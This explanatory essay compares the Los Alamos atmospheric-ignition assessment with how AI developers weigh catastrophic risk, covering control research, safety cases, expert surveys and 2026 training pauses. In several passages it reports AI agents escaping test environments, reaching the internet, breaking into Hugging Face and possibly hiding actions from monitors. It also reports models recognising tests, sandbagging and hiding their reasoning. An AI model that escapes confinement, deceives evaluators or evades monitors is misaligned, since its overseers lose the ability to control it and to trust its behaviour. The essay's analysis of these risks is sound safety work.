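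AI developers do have some regular patterns to work with. They can measure a model's perplexity, which shows how well it predicts the next piece of a text. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and suggested perplexity as part of the measure. But perplexity doesn't show what a model will try to do. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains a model makes by reasoning in steps.

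### Worst cases, margins and checks

The physicists could use the worst case for nitrogen in their calculation because it was bounded. Nobody knows of a similar bound on an AI system's abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run a research institute that warns against building superhuman AI, argue in their 2025 book that these abilities are not capped at the human level. If a developer assumes that a system is hostile and can do anything, disaster follows from that assumption, so the developer learns nothing from the analysis.

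A developer can still assume the worst about one input, the system's goals. Researchers in AI control assume that a model is trying to defeat its safeguards, and test whether the safeguards hold anyway. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar practice, in which the company has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their test environments and reach the internet. As with the nitrogen assumption, a good result would hold whatever the system's actual goals were. But it would hold only for models no more capable than those tested, and a model that deliberately underperformed would make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

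The safety factor in LA-602 is easy to interpret because it compares two rates in the same units. For AI, perplexity measures only the model's ability, and researchers have no agreed measure of human control to compare with it. OpenAI wants the criteria for crossing its first limit to focus on whether developers can monitor a model. It has also found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, InfoCom reports. This is reason to think the safety margin is shrinking, though nobody can say how large it was at the start.

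Once LA-602 was public, anyone with the right training could check it from the printed pages, but checking a claim about an AI model requires access to the model. OpenAI published its models' perplexity values in November 2026, but they come from the company's internal code, and InfoCom says outsiders cannot verify them.

Outside checks have begun in another form. That month OpenAI signed agreements with four research groups, which will examine its models from inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms. Apollo Research will have six people there for four months. They will test claims, for example that training did not reward models for working against their developers and that monitors would notice the reasoning behind any attempt to do so. OpenAI may ask for confidential details to be removed from their reports, but not merely because a finding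 is unfavourable. AI developers may do better on outside checks than Los Alamos did before Trinity, though the public still has to take the assessors' word for anything OpenAI keeps confidential.

### The Compton constant

In May 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called on AI companies to calculate their risk as he believed Compton had done. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in AI development two years earlier. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he says in The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). He thought that if several companies agreed on a figure, governments would have the political will to set global safety rules.

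The number Tegmark wanted is the "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of an artificial superintelligence, a system more capable than humans in every respect. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek, Tegmark and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term and defines it for a single attempt to keep such a system under control.

The name "Compton constant" is unfortunate, because Compton is known for setting a limit on acceptable risk rather than for calculating the risk. The probability of losing control is also not a constant, because it depends on the system and on how people supervise it. Engels and colleagues call the Compton story apocryphal, but they give his figure as 3 in 100,000, ten times the one Pearl Buck printed. The Guardian misstates it, as Horgan does, as one in three million.

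Engels and colleagues studied games in which a weaker AI model tries to supervise or catch a stronger one, but they did not calculate the Compton constant. They estimated that supervision would succeed between 9.4 and 51.7 percent of the time when the stronger model was 400 Elo points ahead in general ability. In chess, where Elo ratings come from, a player with that lead should win about ten games out of eleven.

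These percentages depend on several assumptions. The researchers measured general ability with a public ranking based on which model's answers people prefer, and they admit this may partly reflect style. They fitted straight lines to each model's skill at the games and assumed the lines continue for stronger models. They also assumed that supervision works as a chain, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every link has to hold, so they multiplied the chances as if the links were independent. If each of five links held 90 percent of the time, the chain would hold 59 percent of the time.

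The games are simple. In one, a model hides a flaw in a computer program and another model looks for it. In the game with the lowest success rate, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a company, a second plays its monitor, and a third tells the story and decides who won. The models deceive because the researchers told them to, and Engels and colleagues note that playing at escape is very different from escaping. The best result is less reassuring than it looks because it comes from a game in which a judge chooses between two sides of a debate, where tossing a coin would succeed half the time.

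Tegmark told The Guardian that he had calculated a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He may have taken the number from two of the four games, in which supervision fails about 90 percent of the time. If so, it is the failure rate in a game with a chosen gap in ability, and the rate in the debate game was 48 percent.

Unlike the worst case in LA-602, the figure can't serve as an upper bound either, because some of the assumptions behind the games overstate the risk and others understate it. People would often spot the hidden flaws that the supervising models missed, but real attacks can spread across many files and be much harder to find.

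### Safety cases and ratings in words

A developer can also argue that a system is safe without putting a number on the risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. Engineers have long written safety cases for dangerous machinery. LA-602 resembles one because it sets out a claim, the evidence for it and the remaining doubts. However, no rule obliged the physicists to present it to anyone before the test.

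On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed applying the method to the training of the company's most advanced models. It said structured safety documents "should be required" before any developer continues training such models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and the training rewards the attempts that succeed. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

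The proposal calls for arguments about how training shapes a model's behaviour and how the developer confines and monitors the model. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the review that follows. A second employee writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and estimates the risk independently, and the training team has to reply. The dissenting employee's role is close to that of one of the two teams that Ord thought the Manhattan Project should have used. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the training. But the company employs everyone in the process, and neither 卜 nor The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* mentions a numerical limit on the risk.

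The September proposal covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. By November OpenAI was using safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and again before public release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubts the plan would be enough but thinks carrying it out fully would be a great improvement.

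OpenAI's case relies on four layers of protection, so that one can prevent harm if another fails. If each layer failed once in a hundred attempts and the failures were independent, all four would fail once in 100 million attempts. For a single attempt, that risk would be below Compton's limit. But a capable system trying to escape would look for a weakness that several layers share, so the real risk could be far higher. Nobody knows how much higher, so a safety case for AI is still an argument rather than a calculation.

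In its 2026 system cards, which are reports on the abilities and dangers of its models, Anthropic rated risks in phrases such as "very low" and did not give a probability. This avoids false precision, but readers can take the same phrase to mean very different things. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so someone who takes "very low" to mean a one in a million chance of killing everybody is accepting 8,300 expected deaths, while someone who takes it to mean one in a thousand is accepting 8.3 million. Kent made the same complaint about the "comfortable" margin at Brookhaven.

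### What the experts believe

Many people who quote a probability of extinction from AI are quoting a survey or one expert's opinion. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey that asked AI researchers about extinction or extreme disempowerment, which includes futures where people survive but lose control of what happens to them. The median answer was 10 percent. A quarter of the researchers gave 1 percent or less, and another quarter gave 25 percent or more.

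The next table compares this result with an earlier survey and three individual estimates. The rows do not all refer to the same outcome.

| Who | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or extreme disempowerment | Median 10%, middle half 1% to 25% |
| AI researchers, 2022 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 5% to 10%, depending on the wording |
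| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills everyone within ten years | More than 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI kills everyone within ten years | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI | Extinction because of smarter-than-human AI | About 50% |

Some experts give much lower figures. Engels and colleagues report that Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, considers the risk of losing control negligible. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practised forecasters, asked in late spring 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population, a threshold far short of extinction. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* relays Bloomberg's summary that nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, that it probably won't, and that the odds are still worryingly high.

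These figures are opinions because nobody can trace them back to measured inputs. A reader who doubted the safety factor of 1.6 could change the cross section behind it and recalculate, but Hubinger's 10 percent has no such input to change. Amanda Shendruk argues in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) that such a figure sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim without data behind it. Hinton said of his own estimate that "nobody knows how to estimate it". The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* adds that predictions like Irving's are impossible to test.

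The wording of a question can also change the answer in ways that would make no sense in a calculation. In the 2022 survey, one group of researchers gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another group gave a median estimate of 10 percent for the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so the second figure should have been no higher than the first.

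A forecast about AI may also depend on what people do in response to forecasts. A reader of Hanania's article suggested that some low estimates assume governments will ban or restrict the technology. If so, it would be a mistake to cite those estimates as a reason not to restrict it. The Los Alamos calculation did not have this problem, because whether nitrogen would ignite did not depend on what Bethe or Teller expected.

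Even so, the opinions can still have some value as credences. Very few researchers have said how much risk they would accept, but AI Impacts found one, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that his limit "might be as high as" 2 percent if AI would answer humanity's greatest questions. The survey medians are all above his limit, and a 10 percent risk is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. The two ways of judging would agree only if the surveyed experts were wrong by several orders of magnitude.

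### Repeating the gamble

Trinity was a single event, and most of the question about bombs of that size was over within a second. AI developers train one model after another, each more capable than the last, and may take a new risk each time. If every step carries the same chance p of catastrophe and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance of getting through all n steps safely. The table shows how a small risk at each step adds up, and how many steps it takes for catastrophe to become more likely than not.

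| Risk per step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | Steps to pass 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in a million | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.3% | about 231,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% | 693 |
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% | 69 |
| 1 in 10 | 65% | 99.997% | nearly 100% | 7 |

Engels and colleagues use the same reasoning to define a "control half-life", the time it takes for the chance of still being in control to fall to one half. If developers took a 1 in 100 risk every month, the half-life would be a little under six years. Taking that risk once a year would make the half-life 69 years, so slowing down helps even if no single step becomes safer. The count has to include every developer's steps, so a company that stops removes only its own steps from the total.

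The formula overstates the risk if the steps are not independent. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that its whole approach to alignment is flawed, and that any such flaw would cause a catastrophe with the first model. If the first model causes no catastrophe, the approach is sound and the next 99 models add no risk. The total risk is therefore 1 percent, but the formula would give 63 percent. Atmospheric ignition was close to this case, since a second bomb like Trinity would have added no risk.

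AI development probably lies between the two patterns. A model that behaves well is some evidence that the next one will, because developers train them in similar ways. But a more capable model can do things its predecessor could not, much as the hydrogen bomb created conditions that Trinity had not. The formula also doesn't account for how the risk per step may rise as models become more capable, or fall as safeguards improve.

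### A system that can recognise a test

Zucker could fire nitrogen at nitrogen in Oak Ridge and rely on the result anywhere on Earth, because nitrogen behaves the same whether or not anyone is measuring it. An AI model, however, can learn to recognise when its developers are testing it, and may behave better during the test than it would afterwards.

OpenAI considers this likely enough to plan for it. Under its September guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour, and The Indian Express reports that they should also set thresholds beyond which a run may not continue. The guidelines are also meant to stop models from learning to hide their reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. If the software that scores a model had access to this reasoning, the model might learn to write innocent-looking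 reasoning while behaving badly. OpenAI therefore wants the scoring software to have access only to the result.

A safety test is less informative if dangerous models can recognise it and behave well during it. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 percent chance that a model has dangerous aims, and that a test catches nine out of ten such models and never fails a safe one. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 1.1 percent. If dangerous models recognise the test half the time and behave well whenever they do, a pass lowers the chance only to about 5.8 percent. If they always recognise it, a pass provides no evidence of safety and the chance stays at 10 percent.

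A developer who does not know how often models recognise tests can't tell which of these applies. More tests of the same kind would not help much, because a model that recognises one may recognise them all. The physicists had to worry about mistakes in their measurements, but not that the air would behave differently because it was being tested.

### Evidence from staged development

Developers can reply that they have evidence the Los Alamos physicists could not get. Nobody could ignite a small part of the atmosphere to see whether the fire would spread, but a developer can build a weaker system, let a few people use it and study how it fails. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when the company's own staff were given limited use of a model designed for long tasks, they found failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, used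 the failures to design new tests and better monitoring, and concluded that the experience supported releasing models in stages.

Fermi's reactor in Chicago, which his team also built in stages, is a closer comparison than Trinity for this kind of work. The stages were reasonably safe because the team had a theory for interpreting their neutron counts, and because delayed neutrons gave them time to react.

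AI developers can count failures, but they have no theory for judging how many, or what kind, would mean that a system is close to escaping control. They also can't be sure they would have time to respond. OpenAI's own example can support either view, because the failures were discovered only after the model had passed the earlier tests and people had started using it. The late discovery did no lasting harm in this case, where the company could switch the model off.

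David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026. He argued that OpenAI fixes problems only as they emerge, which cannot work once a failure is irreversible. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he wants AI companies to learn from the redundancy and planning of nuclear engineering and aviation. Those industries also learned from accidents, but people survived even the worst of them and could study what went wrong. A loss of control over AGI might leave no one to do so.

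Staged development therefore gives better evidence about the next model than about the one that might be able to resist correction. In Teller's terms, building AI in small steps shortens each extrapolation from known facts. But at some point a developer has to go from systems that could not take control even if they tried to one that perhaps could, and no amount of experience with the weaker systems can provide complete evidence about that step.

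### If alignment is hard

Yudkowsky and Soares think the risk from AGI is larger than the small chance of enormous disaster that the comparison with Trinity suggests. They argue that engineers can't inspect a system's plans, because developers grow neural networks through training instead of designing them, and that the goals set in training would no longer be the ones that matter once a system could rewrite itself. They conclude that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone will die. Soares told Scripps News that he considers this the most likely outcome.

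Others who are less certain still don't consider the danger remote. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who once put the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 percent, said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Altman and Brockman argue that solving alignment might not be enough, because people could lose control even of a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what they could understand.

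Much of the disagreement over the size of the risk comes from disagreement about how hard alignment is. This question has a right answer that people do not yet know, as did the question of whether nitrogen would ignite. A careful project might run little risk if alignment is easy, but catastrophe could be the normal result if alignment is hard and the project goes ahead anyway. The overall risk is the average of the risks in these two cases, weighted by how likely each case is. Ord and colleagues use a formula of the same form for flawed safety arguments.

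Suppose a project puts the chance that alignment is hard at 20 percent, and the chance of catastrophe in that case at 90 percent. The total risk is then at least 18 percent, however safe AGI would be if alignment were easy. To get below Compton's limit of three in a million, the project would have to put the chance that alignment is hard below about 1 in 300,000. No existing test or safety case comes close to supporting that much confidence.

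## What do governments and AI companies do now when they cannot rule out a catastrophe?

No AI developer can show that its risk is below a limit as strict as Compton's, so governments and companies are already deciding how to proceed without being able to show this. Their actions in 2026 are the closest evidence of how a state-backed AGI project would treat a danger it could not rule out. These actions are better evidence than their statements, because it is easy to promise to stop when nobody has to stop yet.

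### Government plans

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, publicly asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. MeriTalk reported that this was the first of the Commission's 32 recommendations. According to The Washington Times (2024), the aim was to surpass anything China had created. One critic objected that the Commission had little evidence for its case. The objection matters because the Americans of 1942 also assumed that a rival was racing them, although Germany's leaders had already decided against a full programme.

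Two years later, there is no public sign that Congress has funded such a project. The closest thing in form is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. In the order, he called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and put the Department of Energy, whose laboratories include Los Alamos, in charge. But the mission is meant to speed up scientific research by training AI models on the government's scientific data and giving researchers a shared computing platform. It is not an AGI project, because the order's goals do not include building a system that matches people at nearly all intellectual work.

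The government's measures of autumn 2026 have less to do with an AGI project. On 29 September Trump hosted executives of the leading AI companies, who signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* describes it as a voluntary agreement under which the companies would in effect police themselves. The accord's name comes from Trump. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* reports that he ordered federal agencies that day to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows.

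Trump did not intend the accord to slow anyone down. Three days before it, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Washington announced the channel, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, on 25 September, along with plans for a regular dialogue on AI. It could help both countries respond to an accident, but it does not limit what either may build. On the day of the accord, Trump also said he did not want to work with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*.

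Trump named the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. The force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the government's role should be. It coordinates policy, so it is not itself an AGI project, though it could recommend one. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that it will not work as an AI research laboratory.

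Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) quotes Clayton as saying, "The risk of not being first is high," and adding that being first would "better enable us to address those risks". This reasoning makes sense for dangers from an adversary's AI, but less so for a system that escapes its own developers, because whoever builds it first also meets the danger first. Similarly, if Teller's fear of atmospheric ignition had been right, beating Germany to the bomb would only have meant igniting the atmosphere sooner.

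The Commission's plan is therefore the only one of these that describes a state-backed AGI project, and nobody is publicly carrying it out. A secret project could exist, as the Manhattan Project did in 1943. But the known work on AGI in the United States belongs to private companies, which the government encourages to win but does not direct, so this section has to use their behaviour as a substitute for that of a state project.

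### Anthropic's condition for pausing

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company needs as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but Anthropic dropped it in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

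The change made the decision to stop depend on rivals as well as on risk. Compton's limit, as Pearl Buck reported it, had no exception for Germany. Anthropic's exception lets the company continue when the race is closest, which is also when it has the most reason to cut corners. If three companies adopted the same rule and stayed within a few weeks of one another, none would ever have to pause, however dangerous they all thought the next model was.

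A serious argument for the exception is that a company that stops alone removes only its own share of the risk, and the world may end up in more danger if its rivals are less careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is also a kind of stop rule, but it would not apply to a company that was only very unsure whether safe AI is possible.

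### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI adopted a rule for halting development before it needed one. Its Preparedness Framework defines levels of dangerous ability in several fields, including cyberattacks. The April 2025 version commits OpenAI to halting further development of a model at the highest level, "Critical", until it has specified safeguards strict enough for that level. The harms it had in mind were severe but well short of extinction, such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without similar safeguards.

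On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, an unreleased model, was at the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Some Astra training and testing continued because it met the new security requirements, while "a significant number of workloads" waited.

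One of OpenAI's new safeguards is a limited stop rule. Automated detectors watch the activity inside a model and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems, which examine what the model did. If those systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so whoever wants to continue has to justify it. Nobody at Los Alamos or NASA is known to have worked under a rule like this for a danger to the whole world. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers.

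For the larger decision, OpenAI had chosen the trigger for stopping long before Astra, but it wrote the conditions for continuing while it was waiting to continue. OpenAI says it "defined and started implementing" the stronger security requirements in the weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was also rewriting the framework itself. People set rules in advance so that they can't adjust them under pressure, and OpenAI lost much of that protection, although the new conditions may well be stricter than any it would have written in 2025, when it had no such incident to learn from.

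OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. On 1 September it classed Astra as Critical, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. The first release came 27 days after OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical ability. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks.

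The Critical rating thus led to tighter security and restricted access, not the end of the model. OpenAI did the same on 5 November with GPT-6 Cyber, a Critical-rated model built to find and exploit security flaws, giving it to a small group of vetted customers. The decision had benefits as well as risks. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that the browser's maker considered highly serious, and that the maker had begun to release fixes.

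### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The company resumed training on 1 October, after an eleven-day pause.

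During the pause, OpenAI let teams of AI agents attack its defences. According to the results quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, agents escaped from their test environments, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated when they were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and cut off internet access. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a harder one.

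OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, so for most of the month outsiders could not have known about or questioned the company's judgement that its safeguards were good enough. The day before the announcement, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems in an earlier review. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had since fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that they had not verified this. Outsiders found serious faults when they had the chance to look, though their findings don't show that the September repairs were poor.

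During the pause, OpenAI also said it would not release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as planned. It announced this on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed "within scope and authorization". Jain called the bar "extremely high" but did not define it in the remarks Beaumont quotes. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after that announcement.

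### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic's delay is unusual because no accident prompted it. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reprints the announcement of 30 November. The company decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard of security and alignment than the company had at the time, so it delayed pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

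Amodei also said that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and the delay could get longer.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical personal newsletter, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training start. The company also decides for itself when it has met the higher standard. The newsletter still accepts that the delay is real, because Anthropic mentioned it in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The prospectus also listed safety measures as a risk to investors because they could slow the company's progress relative to competitors.

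### How the pauses compare with Los Alamos

The table puts the same five questions to the ignition assessment and to the four decisions of 2026.

| Case | Stop rule set in advance? | Who judged? | Was the finding public? | What stopped? | For how long? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition, 1942–45 | None known from the time | The project's theorists | Not before Trinity | Nothing | – |
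| OpenAI, August 2026 | Yes, but without the conditions for continuing | OpenAI | Yes | Some training, including the largest run | Two weeks for models meant for release; the largest run until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | No published rule for this case | OpenAI | The pause was, but its end came out 22 days late | Training of the most capable models | 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | An internal bar | OpenAI | Yes | One release | A successor came out after 50 days |
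| Anthropic, November 2026 | No, the company had just raised its standard | Anthropic | Yes, in outline | The start of one training run | At least six weeks |

The companies were more open than the Manhattan Project and more willing to interrupt their work. The comparison is a little unfair to Los Alamos, because the physicists trusted their answer and saw no reason to stop, whereas some of OpenAI's agents had already broken out.

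Little has changed about who judges the risk. In every row of the table, the people who decided worked for the organisation that wanted to proceed. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to involve outside evaluators, but none of these evaluators is known to have had the power to prevent a restart. They resemble the committee that oversaw NASA's lunar quarantine in this respect.

A state-backed project might be less open than today's companies. The public knows of these pauses because the companies chose to announce them, or because journalists and investors were watching. A government that treated AGI as a military secret could conceal both the warning and the decision, as the American government did with LA-602 for more than 25 years.

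### Restraint or pressure?

The pauses can count as evidence of restraint, because no law required them and the companies gave something up by pausing. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research and gave up a product launch on the eve of its own conference. Anthropic slowed down although its rivals were close behind, which is more than its February policy required. It had also held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote, in a post that Tech Trenches quotes, that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

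The pauses can also be read less favourably, because they were short. Apart from the delay to Mythos, none is known to have lasted longer than about seven weeks. Amodei himself says the American companies are a few months apart, so a company can pause for that long without losing its place. Most sales also continued. Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra while it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The delay to Mythos was longer, but a company that keeps a finished model off the market can still use it to develop the next one.

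Anthropic's 14-day rule gives a rough idea of how much competition matters. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. Acting alone, Anthropic waits about a fifth as long. The difference may partly reflect caution about an untested rule, but it is what one would expect of a company that thinks a longer wait is right and believes it can't wait that long unless its rivals do too.

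A short pause does not by itself show that pressure ended it too early, since the company may have finished the repairs. OpenAI found specific faults, fixed them and resumed. Most were faults with known repairs, such as software flaws, faulty network settings and gaps in monitoring. Alignment has no known repair of that sort. The pauses show that the companies will stop for a problem they expect to solve in weeks, but give much less evidence about what they would do if they found one they had no idea how to solve.

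Amodei would reply that the danger is not fixed. He rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" and argues that the right choices can make the risks very small. In 1945, waiting could have improved the physicists' knowledge but could not have made nitrogen any safer, whereas time spent on safeguards can make an AI system less dangerous, so even a short pause may be worthwhile. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work will be enough, and that Anthropic's strategy depends on this being true. If alignment is hard, six weeks of careful work might leave most of the danger in place.

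OpenAI's leaders have since proposed firmer rules. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that all developers agree on a limit to their models' abilities and stay below it until they can monitor the models better. He did not say where the limit should be, and Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that no company had agreed to one. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму* (2026) reports that a week later OpenAI said it would be better to give up superintelligence than to risk losing control of humanity's future. Compton similarly said it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk the bomb ending humanity, but he never had to act on that view.

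Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported on 24 November that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering whether to keep future models inside their laboratories or to stop training more advanced ones. Neither company had announced a decision to do either. The article relayed an Axios investigation based on interviews with more than two dozen people who knew of the companies' discussions. Employees said some unreleased models were more capable than anything on the market and harder to control in internal tests, and that the public might never get some of them. Keeping the models inside would protect customers, but Anthropic told Axios that it would not remove the risk.

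## If alignment is hard, does the episode speak for an AGI project or for a halt?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in 2026 mostly lasted weeks. If alignment takes years or decades to solve, somebody will have to wait much longer. Supporters of a single AGI project think it could wait that long because it would have no close rival. Supporters of a halt reply that people hired to build AGI would find reasons to go ahead, so everyone has to stop together. Both sides can find support in what happened at Los Alamos.

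### The case for a single project

The warning about the atmosphere came from inside the bomb project, which was so secret that outsiders could hardly have raised it. The physicists who investigated it erred towards overstating the danger wherever they were unsure. Ord gives them credit for taking the warning seriously, since some scientific teams would have dismissed it.

An AGI project would depend on its own staff in the same way. The technical teams working directly with a model would be the first to know of a new danger, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*.

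Companies have such staff too, but a single project might have more time. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) explains that pooling the West's computing power could widen the American lead over China, leaving more time to slow down or pause later, when AI first becomes capable enough to threaten human survival. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that one project could set a single standard for stopping, without the risk that the least careful company would gain by ignoring it.

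A single project would also make it harder for one optimist to decide for everyone. Ord describes the unilateralist's curse, which arises when several parties can each take a risky step alone. The step then happens as soon as the most optimistic of them thinks it worthwhile. Suppose five developers each have a 10 percent chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 41 percent. If the five had to decide by majority vote, the chance would be less than 1 percent. In practice they would rely on similar tests and make similar mistakes, so voting would help less.

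Fermi accepted such a vote in March 1939, when he wanted to publish papers on the possibility of a chain reaction and Szilard and Teller, who wanted to keep them secret, outnumbered him. A halt, like a project, would stop one optimist from deciding for everyone, so the need to prevent that is a stronger argument against leaving AGI to competing companies than for a project.

Los Alamos supports the claim about insiders better than the claim about time. By July 1945 the project had no close rival, but it kept to its planned test date even though more time would have helped it protect people from fallout.

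### The case for a halt

People can want AI developers to be more cautious without thinking the Trinity test was a mistake. Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, writes that he could accept the test because the evidence against ignition was overwhelming. He would have opposed it if the evidence had been much weaker, and thinks even a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom would probably have been too high.

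Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before he resigned, objects to leaving the decision to a system's builders. He doesn't trust them to judge its dangers critically, even if they have worked hard on its safety. The Manhattan Project kept its work secret from most of Congress. Ord is also uneasy, pointing out that a typical academic paper gets more outside review than the ignition calculation did.

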